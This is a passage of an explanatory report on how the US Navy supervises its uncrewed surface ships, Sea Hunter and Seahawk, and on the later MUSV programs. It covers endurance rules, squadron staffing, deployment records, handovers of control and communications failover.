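| What happens if the link fails? | The ship continues through ordinary gaps, but no rule for a long outage is public | The ship continues, but actions needing approval may have to wait |
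| Who approves an attack? | Nobody, because the prototype was unarmed | The operations center |
| Is there room for people? | No permanent accommodation | Berths for twelve for seven days |
| How long must the ship last? | A notional 70-day mission | 90 days without human maintenance |

### From months to weeks

In its later programs, the Navy still wanted a ship that could leave the pier by itself. In July 2019 it asked companies to propose a Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MUSV), which would travel to its operating area without a host ship and carry out its mission autonomously, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Releases MUSV RFP, Official Stresses Experimentation Before Use*. The Navy's size range for MUSVs was 39 to 164 feet, which includes Sea Hunter's length. The Navy also planned a Large Unmanned Surface Vessel (LUSV).

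Neither program depended on keeping people off the ship altogether. Moldafsky and Fish of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, note in *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* that the Navy's 2021 strategy called for craft that would operate without a crew "or with a minimal crew". In 2025 the GAO reported that the Navy would merge the medium and large programs, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy will consolidate Medium, Large USV programs*. The result was the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC), a ship that would carry weapons or sensors in shipping containers.

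In its July 2025 solicitation for MASC, the Navy ranked what it wanted in three tiers. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reprints the ranking. In every design, people would control the ship from a station on shore or on another vessel. The top tier includes avoiding collisions under COLREGS, identifying types of vessel and continuing the mission safely after losing contact. The middle tier includes controlling several ships from one station. Accommodation for eight people for up to 14 days is in the bottom tier, and the Navy didn't want it on the smallest design.

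The Navy kept Overlord's lost-link rule almost unchanged but made berths optional. Much of the labor saving depends on supervising several ships at once, which the Navy considered desirable but not a top priority.

The Navy became less specific about endurance. Its budget request for fiscal year 2026 describes "weeks-long deployments" and ocean crossings, whereas DARPA had promised months. The MASC solicitation calls for "extended operation times" without maintenance or repair but omits the 90-day figure. The lower expectations may have been realistic after Sea Hunter's engine trouble. Shorter deployments also made the supervisor's job easier, because the ship had less time to wear out before returning to port.

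Congress then moved closer to DARPA's original position on crews. Section 130 of the defense authorization act of December 2025 barred the Navy from contracting for the first version of MASC until it certified that the ships would be purpose-built to operate "without human support systems". That wording appears to rule out the optional berths.

Section 122 of the same act set a minimum for endurance. Contracts to design or build medium or large uncrewed ships must require 720 continuous hours (30 days) of operation without maintenance or repair of the main propulsion system or the electrical system. The Navy can choose which system to test, and the test can take place on land. This minimum is a third of Overlord's 90 days, but it is legally binding. The Navy can't accept a ship until it certifies that the test succeeded.

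Outsiders can't easily judge whether the autonomy software has kept up with these requirements. Congress asked the GAO to review the Navy's work on technologies for autonomous vessels, and the GAO responded with a classified report, according to its *Navy's Robotic Autonomous Systems*.

### The 2026 competition

In March 2026 the Navy canceled MASC and started another competition, again called MUSV. Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's purchases of robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, its director of surface warfare, explained the decision to a Senate subcommittee in April. In their written statement, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026), they argued that industry's ships were now mature enough to buy without another round of government prototypes.

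Section 130 names only MASC, so it probably doesn't bind the new program, although Congress could extend it. Section 122 covers medium uncrewed ships in general and almost certainly applies.

The new ship must travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with a 25-ton load, according to Barrett (2026) in *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing*. The trip takes 100 hours, or just over four days. The ship must also operate autonomously day and night, and report its condition to the remote control station without being asked. Barrett doesn't mention any requirement for berths.

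The requirement that most affects supervision is radio silence. On command, the ship must stop all radio emissions and keep operating autonomously. Warships go silent because an enemy can locate them by their transmissions. A silent ship could still receive orders, but it couldn't report a fault, request help or answer a radio call from another ship. Its automatic health reports would have to wait until the silence ended.

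Supervision would then be sparse because a commander had chosen to limit it for concealment, whereas in ACTUV the reason was distance. The effect on the software is much the same, since it has to operate without a human until contact resumes.

Radio silence also makes navigation harder, because radar emits radio waves and was Sea Hunter's main means of finding other vessels. The new ships need cameras or other passive sensors good enough to replace radar, including at night.

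The Navy nevertheless wants people to be responsible for these ships, and sometimes close to them. Gassler and Trinque wrote that crewed ships would "assure command and control" in the hardest combat conditions. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), Trinque said that teaming crewed and uncrewed ships would use "local autonomy" without giving up the accountability of command at sea. He also told senators that the Navy needs sailors, including for its USVs.

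Keeping a crewed ship nearby is a change from ACTUV, which was supposed to spare crewed ships the trip. A destroyer can reach the uncrewed ship by short-range radio when an enemy is jamming satellites, which solves part of the lost-link problem. But the uncrewed ship saves less if a crewed ship has to sail with it. The Navy could still send uncrewed ships out alone on quieter missions.

Gassler and Trinque also described arrangements in which contractors would operate the ships, and sometimes own them. A company's employee might then do the monitoring that was assigned to the military in the DARPA and Overlord programs. They didn't explain in their statement who would hold tactical control in that case, which would matter most for an armed ship.

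Seven companies, including Leidos, went on to the sea trials. DefenseScoop's *Navy creating new marketplace for maritime drones* (2026) describes a 46-page test plan with three phases over six days, using real and simulated traffic. Each company that passed would receive $15 million.

Saronic Technologies says its 180-foot Marauder completed more than 140 scenarios without failure in eight days of continuous operation. *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in some scenarios the ship had to detect, track and follow other vessels without active radar. This is strong evidence that a ship can handle traffic without it, at least under test conditions, but weaker evidence about supervision, because neither Saronic nor the Navy has said how often operators intervened or whether anyone was aboard.

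On September 29, 2026, the Navy announced that it would buy 30 ships, ten each from Saronic, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Galliano Marine Services. According to *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026), all seven companies had completed the trials, so Leidos, which built Sea Hunter, lost at the final selection. The ships will cost an average of $40 million each, twice DARPA's target for ACTUV without adjusting for inflation, but they have to carry much heavier payloads. Gassler had told senators in April that the Navy might eventually buy about 70, each with a planned life of five years.

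The Navy expects the first deliveries before the end of September 2027. Marauder's eight days total 192 hours, about a quarter of the 720 hours that Section 122 requires. Saronic will therefore need a much longer run of the ship's engines or electrical system before the Navy can accept it.

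## How Navy crews have supervised these ships

While the Pentagon was writing rules for later ships, Navy sailors were learning to run Sea Hunter and its sister ship, Seahawk. DARPA had imagined a supervisor on shore who would check on a ship from time to time. The Navy formed a squadron for its uncrewed ships and has often put their supervisors on a nearby destroyer.

### The squadron and its contractors

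The Office of Naval Research transferred Sea Hunter to Surface Development Squadron One, a San Diego unit that tries out new ships and tactics, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Moves Sea Hunter From ONR To SURFDEVRON One*. Leidos delivered Seahawk to the same squadron in April 2021. On May 13, 2022, the Navy set up a separate unit for uncrewed ships under Commander Jeremiah Daley, according to the Pacific Fleet's Naval Surface Force. That unit has since become Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One, with headquarters at Port Hueneme, California. Both ships are in San Diego, about 150 miles down the coast, according to the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025).

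The squadron splits its ships among divisions. Division 12 has operated Sea Hunter and the Overlord ship Ranger (Davidson, 2026, *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour*), and Division 13 was operating Seahawk by April 2026. The officers in charge are fairly junior. In May 2026, a lieutenant who had been fire control officer on a destroyer took command of Division 12 (Davidson, 2026, *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony*). Part of the job is to develop procedures for using uncrewed ships with the rest of the fleet, so the Navy evidently doesn't regard them as settled.

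The Navy has also created a career path for officers who specialize in uncrewed ships and an enlisted specialty called robotics warfare specialist. Two ensigns were the first junior officers to complete a twelve-month tour with the squadron, according to the Navy.

The squadron had 145 sailors in March 2026, according to Davidson (2026), in *USVRON-1 earns second consecutive Unit Tactics Award*. A year earlier, the Naval Surface Force had listed four prototypes under its control: Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Ranger and Mariner. That makes about 36 sailors per ship, but most of them probably aren't supervising, because even having two people watch every ship at all times would take only about 34 people, less than a quarter of the squadron. The rest would be available for maintenance, training, harbor crews and headquarters work.

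The figure of 145 counts only sailors, but civilians have also done much of the work. At a large exercise in 2022, the Navy's program office for uncrewed vessels was still the main operator of the ships, while sailors from Daley's unit controlled "much of the practical execution", according to the U.S. Navy's *Capable, Adaptive, Partners* (2022). Leidos later won a contract to manage, operate and maintain Sea Hunter, Seahawk and three Overlord ships for up to three years. Shephard Media put the contract's maximum value at about $95 million.

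That averages about $17,000 per ship per day over five ships and three years. Littlefield had estimated $15,000 to $20,000 a day for a ship like Sea Hunter. The match is partly a coincidence, because the contract also covers days in port, three of the ships are much larger than Sea Hunter, and the Navy pays its sailors separately.

### From a shore center to two destroyers

In April 2021 the Pacific Fleet held an exercise with 29 uncrewed aircraft, ships and underwater craft, including Sea Hunter and Seahawk. Staff controlled the exercise from the 3rd Fleet's Joint Operation Center in San Diego, according to Janes. Vice Admiral Roy Kitchener, who then led the Navy's surface forces, later confirmed that the Navy had operated the two ships from there. This was close to DARPA's idea of a supervisor on shore. But the public accounts leave out how many people were watching, how long each ship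 was at sea and whether anyone rode aboard.

The Navy moved the supervisors to sea for Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) 2022, a large international exercise around Hawaii. It ran from June 29 to August 4, according to Jagiello's *Drones of the Water* (2022). Seahawk towed a sonar for the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, and Sea Hunter carried electronic warfare equipment for the destroyer USS William P. Lawrence.

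Defense News gives the most detailed public account of how the Navy staffed such a pairing. A team on the destroyer operated the uncrewed ship and its equipment. Another team elsewhere received the equipment's data and relayed it to the destroyer, because the Navy hadn't yet fully connected the equipment to its sensitive networks. Daley also had people at an operations center in San Diego. People in at least two places therefore supported one 132-foot ship, although much of their work concerned its sonar or electronic warfare equipment rather than its navigation.

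Sea Hunter and Seahawk carried people only when entering or leaving port, but a chase boat accompanied each ship with a master and a chief engineer who could board and take control in an emergency. The first phase at sea lasted 11 days, and the Navy planned two more phases of four days each. Daley said the ships had done more than planned in the first phase, but he didn't say how many times crews had boarded or otherwise intervened. He expected the Navy eventually to operate the ships "unmanned and unescorted and over the horizon".

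Command was more complicated than DARPA's single-supervisor model suggested. Seahawk was under the command of the Fitzgerald, which reported to a Singaporean colonel, who reported to a South Korean admiral, who reported to an Australian commodore. The console operators could run the ship, but several other officers could change the plan they were carrying out.

### An unplanned change of supervisor

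When one of the two destroyers had to drop out of RIMPAC 2022, the Navy's shore center in San Diego took over the destroyer's uncrewed ship, which stayed in the exercise. Brian Fitzpatrick, a manager in the program office, described the transfer as "a few flips on a screen". The Navy had practiced such transfers before, but this one wasn't in the exercise script.

The transfer was easier because the Navy had adopted shared software, the Common Control System. Sea Hunter's original console, the RSCS, worked only with that ship. In DVIDS's *Evolving Command, Control and Communications for Unmanned Systems* (January 2021), Captain Pete Small, who then managed the program office, said that learning a different interface for every craft would burden sailors. The Common Control System was supposed to plan and monitor missions for uncrewed aircraft, ships and underwater craft. Sailors in San Diego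 and on a destroyer could then use the same software to run the same ship.

A transfer also has to leave exactly one person in charge. Otherwise, the old and new consoles might send the ship conflicting courses, or a call for help might go unanswered because each team thought the other had control. The Overlord draft addressed the first problem by requiring a ship to accept orders only from the center that held tactical control. Rear Admiral Casey Moton thought the change at RIMPAC would help build the fleet's trust because it showed that a ship could survive the loss of its supervisor's station.

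The unscripted transfer is also the best public evidence that the Navy kept people on watch ashore even when a destroyer had control, since the center could hardly have taken over smoothly with nobody there.

### Five months across the Pacific

Sea Hunter and Seahawk began their most demanding test on August 7, 2023, when they left Southern California for the western Pacific with two larger ships, Ranger and Mariner. The four ships visited ports in Japan and Australia. By January 15, 2024, they had traveled a combined 46,651 nautical miles, according to the U.S. Navy's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024). Sea Hunter and Seahawk were still finishing some routine operations when Ranger and Mariner returned home.

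Daley told reporters that the ships stayed at sea for 25 to 50 days at a time. The supervisors were at shore facilities or on nearby destroyers, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy tests ‘tactical’ employment of unmanned ships in months-long exercise* (2024). For parts of the deployment, Daley took a small team onto different warships to control the unmanned ships.

He also said that nobody was aboard Sea Hunter or Seahawk "at any point" except when they were entering or leaving port. DefenseScoop's *Navy’s robo-ship quartet completes 5-month exercise sailing the Pacific* (2024) adds that the two ships have no toilets or running water. They have a small bridge where people can steer in harbor.

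This is much stronger evidence that the machinery can run unattended than the first trip to Hawaii, when an escort's crew had to board Sea Hunter and restart an engine. If faults needing a person aboard still occurred about once every 20 days, and Sea Hunter and Seahawk had each made only one 25-day passage, the chance of both finishing without such a fault would have been about 8% (e⁻²·⁵). They probably spent much longer than that at sea, so their machinery had almost certainly become more reliable. This assumes that Daley's statement is literally true, which it could be even if a technician boarded during a port visit.

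The longest stretch, 50 days, was 20 days short of the notional mission Leidos had designed Sea Hunter for. Daley gave the range for all four ships, so the 50-day passage may have been made by Ranger or Mariner, which have room for people.

The accounts are less clear about escorts. They don't mention chase boats, but they don't rule them out. If the four ships sailed together, people on the larger two could have helped the smaller ones. Destroyer crews could also have helped whenever they were nearby.

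The Navy said the ships navigated "primarily" by autonomous systems. If "primarily" meant 98% of the distance, people would have steered for more than 900 nautical miles. Much of that might have been in and around harbors, where the Navy planned to have people in control. The Navy hasn't published the percentage or the reasons for individual interventions, so the deployment is better evidence of how long the ships could run than of how often they needed attention.

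### How many people watch each ship

Daley's staff used the deployment to experiment with different numbers of operators, control different numbers of ships from one console, and move control between ship and shore. Daley said the team had pushed these arrangements to their limit and learned a good deal about how many people were required, but he didn't tell reporters the number.

The ratio matters because the original case for sparse supervision depended on saving labor. According to the 2021 DVIDS article, sailors in command centers could become overloaded as the Navy added uncrewed craft. Keith Wichowski, a Navy engineer quoted there, said the number of operators "cannot scale linearly" with the number of systems. His engineers had stood watches with sailors in the operations center of the Navy's underwater drone squadron to see the problem firsthand.

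The Navy probably keeps a continuous watch even when supervisors have little to do, given the handover at RIMPAC. It hasn't published a watch schedule for Sea Hunter or Seahawk, so nobody outside the squadron can tell how many sailors normally watch each ship, or whether one sailor watches several.

### Sea Hunter's trip home in 2026

According to the U.S. Navy (2026), Sea Hunter returned to RIMPAC in 2026 as the only medium uncrewed ship in the exercise, which ran from June 24 to July 31. In September, Leidos announced that the ship had operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026) also attributes that distance to Leidos.

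Leidos gave no dates for the passage. Traveling 2,000 nautical miles takes a little over eight days at 10 knots and about five and a half at 15 knots. The company also didn't say whether an escort accompanied the ship, where the supervisor was, whether anyone boarded or how often a human intervened.

Sea Hunter had already made the same crossing with an escort in 2019, when it returned from Hawaii in about ten days. Making it without an escort would have been a real advance toward DARPA's plan, but with a boat full of technicians close behind, it would mostly have repeated the 2019 success on an older ship. Leidos said that at RIMPAC Sea Hunter had worked both with a larger naval force and as a "stand-alone platform", which suggests some independence but doesn't establish whether it had an escort on the crossing.

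Leidos is also the only source for its fleet-wide totals of more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours (about 583 days) of autonomous operation. These totals cover all the vessels that use its software, over more than a decade, so they don't show the record of Sea Hunter or Seahawk. Leidos calls the hours "safe" but doesn't define the word or report how often a person took over.

### Seahawk joins a carrier strike group

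In January 2026 Captain Garrett Miller, whose command oversees the squadron, said that Sea Hunter and Seahawk would no longer be experimental, according to Fletcher (2026) in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*. He also said that Seahawk would join a carrier strike group, which is an aircraft carrier and the warships that sail with it. On April 14 officials signed Seahawk over from the Navy's acquisition staff to the operational fleet, putting the ship under the administrative control of the Pacific surface force, as Eshleman (2026) reports in *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*. Administrative control covers matters such as staffing, training and equipment, and is separate from tactical control.

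Five days later, Seahawk was training with the USS Theodore Roosevelt's carrier strike group. A Navy photograph from that day shows a robotics warfare specialist operating Seahawk through a "local teleoperated control system", according to *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026). Teleoperation normally means remote piloting. "Local" probably means the operator was close by, perhaps even on Seahawk's own small bridge. The photograph shows that sailors still steered the ship by hand at times, but not how much of the training they did this way.

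In September the Navy released pictures of the destroyer USS Chafee practicing refueling with Seahawk, one ship following astern of the other, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). A crewed ship has sailors on deck to handle the hose. If Seahawk also needs people aboard for every refueling, it can operate unattended only as long as its fuel lasts.

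Reports differ on when the deployment began. According to The Maritime Executive, the Roosevelt left San Diego on October 8, but Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) gives late September. The earlier date is more likely, since Campbell's *USS Theodore Roosevelt arrives in Pacific ahead of anticipated Middle East deployment* (2026) reported the carrier at sea by September 28. Leidos announced on September 8 that Seahawk was already operating with the group, but it may have been counting the final training before departure.

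On October 14 Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao confirmed that the Roosevelt carrier strike group was the first to deploy with a large uncrewed ship. Sea Hunter, Seahawk and the two Overlord ships had worked with another strike group during the 2023 voyage, but that was an exercise. By mid-October the Navy hadn't disclosed what equipment Seahawk had for the Roosevelt deployment, where its supervisors were or how many there were.

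### What changes inside the group

If Sea Hunter crossed an ocean alone, its supervisor would depend on a satellite link, and the ship might be hundreds of miles from help. In a strike group, the supervisor could sit on a destroyer ten miles away, and short-range radio would be enough for orders and reports. The destroyer's crew could check Seahawk's picture of nearby traffic against their own radar, hear bridge-to-bridge radio calls directly, and send a boat across if an engine stopped.

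An uncrewed ship may also need more frequent contact when it sails with a carrier strike group than when it crosses an ocean alone, which it can do for days on one order. Warships in a group change course and position to suit the carrier, the weather or a threat, and the uncrewed ship needs new instructions whenever its assigned position changes, unless its software can follow the group by itself. Leidos says Seahawk works within the strike group's communications and command arrangements, but it hasn't described how often orders arrive or who sends them.

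Supervision could become sparse again if Seahawk is far from the carrier. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that Seahawk might operate far away as a remote sensor, and that it is slower than the carrier and could fall behind. If the group moved 10 knots faster than Seahawk, for example, the ship would be outside a 21-nautical-mile radio range in about two hours. Its supervisors would then need a satellite or another ship to relay their messages, or one of the escorts would have to stay back.

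In 2022, Clark criticized the practice of pairing each uncrewed ship with a destroyer. He thought it was useful for early experiments because crews could see how much the software could do by itself. In the long run, he wanted uncrewed ships to take direction from a regional or local commander, who would then have more ways to arrange the fleet. That arrangement is closer to DARPA's plan than having each ship always accompany a destroyer.

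Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organization RAND, expected the Navy to use the deployment to find out how reliably it could communicate with Seahawk and whether the ship works best close in or over the horizon. The Navy didn't answer Breaking Defense's questions about its test plans, according to *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*.

| Deployment | Time at sea | Supervisors | Escort and people aboard |
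|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Fleet exercise, 2021 | Unknown | Ashore in San Diego | Unknown |
| RIMPAC, 2022 | 11 days, with two more four-day phases planned | On two destroyers and ashore | A chase boat for each ship; people aboard only in and out of port |
| Western Pacific, 2023–2024 | 25 to 50 days at a time | Ashore and on destroyers | Escort unknown; people aboard only in and out of port |
| Sea Hunter's trip from Hawaii, 2026 | Unknown; more than 2,000 nautical miles | Unknown | Unknown |
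| Seahawk with the Roosevelt group, 2026 | Still deployed in mid-October | Unknown | Crewed warships in the group; people aboard unknown |

The Navy and Leidos report no collision involving Sea Hunter or Seahawk, and no case in which supervisors lost control of either ship, in their accounts of these deployments. They also give no count of interventions for any of the five. The absence of reported collisions is encouraging, because a collision would be hard to hide on a five-month voyage with port visits. These accounts are much weaker evidence that there were no small failures, such as a missed alarm or an hour without contact, which could easily go unreported outside the squadron.

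### When the link to the supervisor fails

Leidos says that Seahawk "maintains control through alternate communications paths" if its main link fails. In this process, called communications failover, the same supervisor can stay in charge while the messages take a different route, for instance through a second satellite network, by direct radio or through a nearby ship. In the transfer at RIMPAC in 2022, by contrast, control moved to another console.

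Leidos hasn't published the procedure, but such systems commonly work like this:

1. The ship and the control station send each other short messages at regular intervals to confirm that the link works.
2. If several messages in a row fail to arrive, both ends try the next path on a list they share.
3. Once a message gets through in both directions, the supervisor can see the ship's condition and send orders again.
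4. If every path fails, the ship follows its rule for a lost link. The Navy's later requirements call for it to continue the mission safely.

The waiting time in the second step is a trade-off. If the ship waits only a few seconds, a wave that briefly blocks its antenna could make it switch for no reason. If it waits five minutes and another ship is closing at 30 knots, the two will be 2.5 nautical miles nearer before the supervisor gets back in touch. In the meantime, the autonomy system can still avoid a collision, but nobody can answer the other ship's captain by radio.

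A second communications path helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose each path is down 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day. If the failures are independent, both will be down at once for about four minutes a day. But if both paths use the same antenna, or an enemy can jam them both, the second may add very little. Seahawk has an advantage in a strike group because a short-range radio link to a destroyer doesn't depend on satellites, and the destroyer can relay messages over its own links.

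Leidos also says that Seahawk has followed its waypoints without GPS and stayed on track when GPS returned. This helps during jamming, because an enemy that blocks satellite communications may well block GPS too. A supervisor who regains contact is then more likely to find the ship where it was planned to be.

Both claims come from Leidos, the builder. Naval Today repeats them alongside remarks by Cao, who discussed the deployment and the extra force the ship could provide, but not its communications. Leidos doesn't report the number of failovers, the switching time or the longest outage, so it is unclear whether Seahawk has ever needed its backup path in service or has only demonstrated it in a test.
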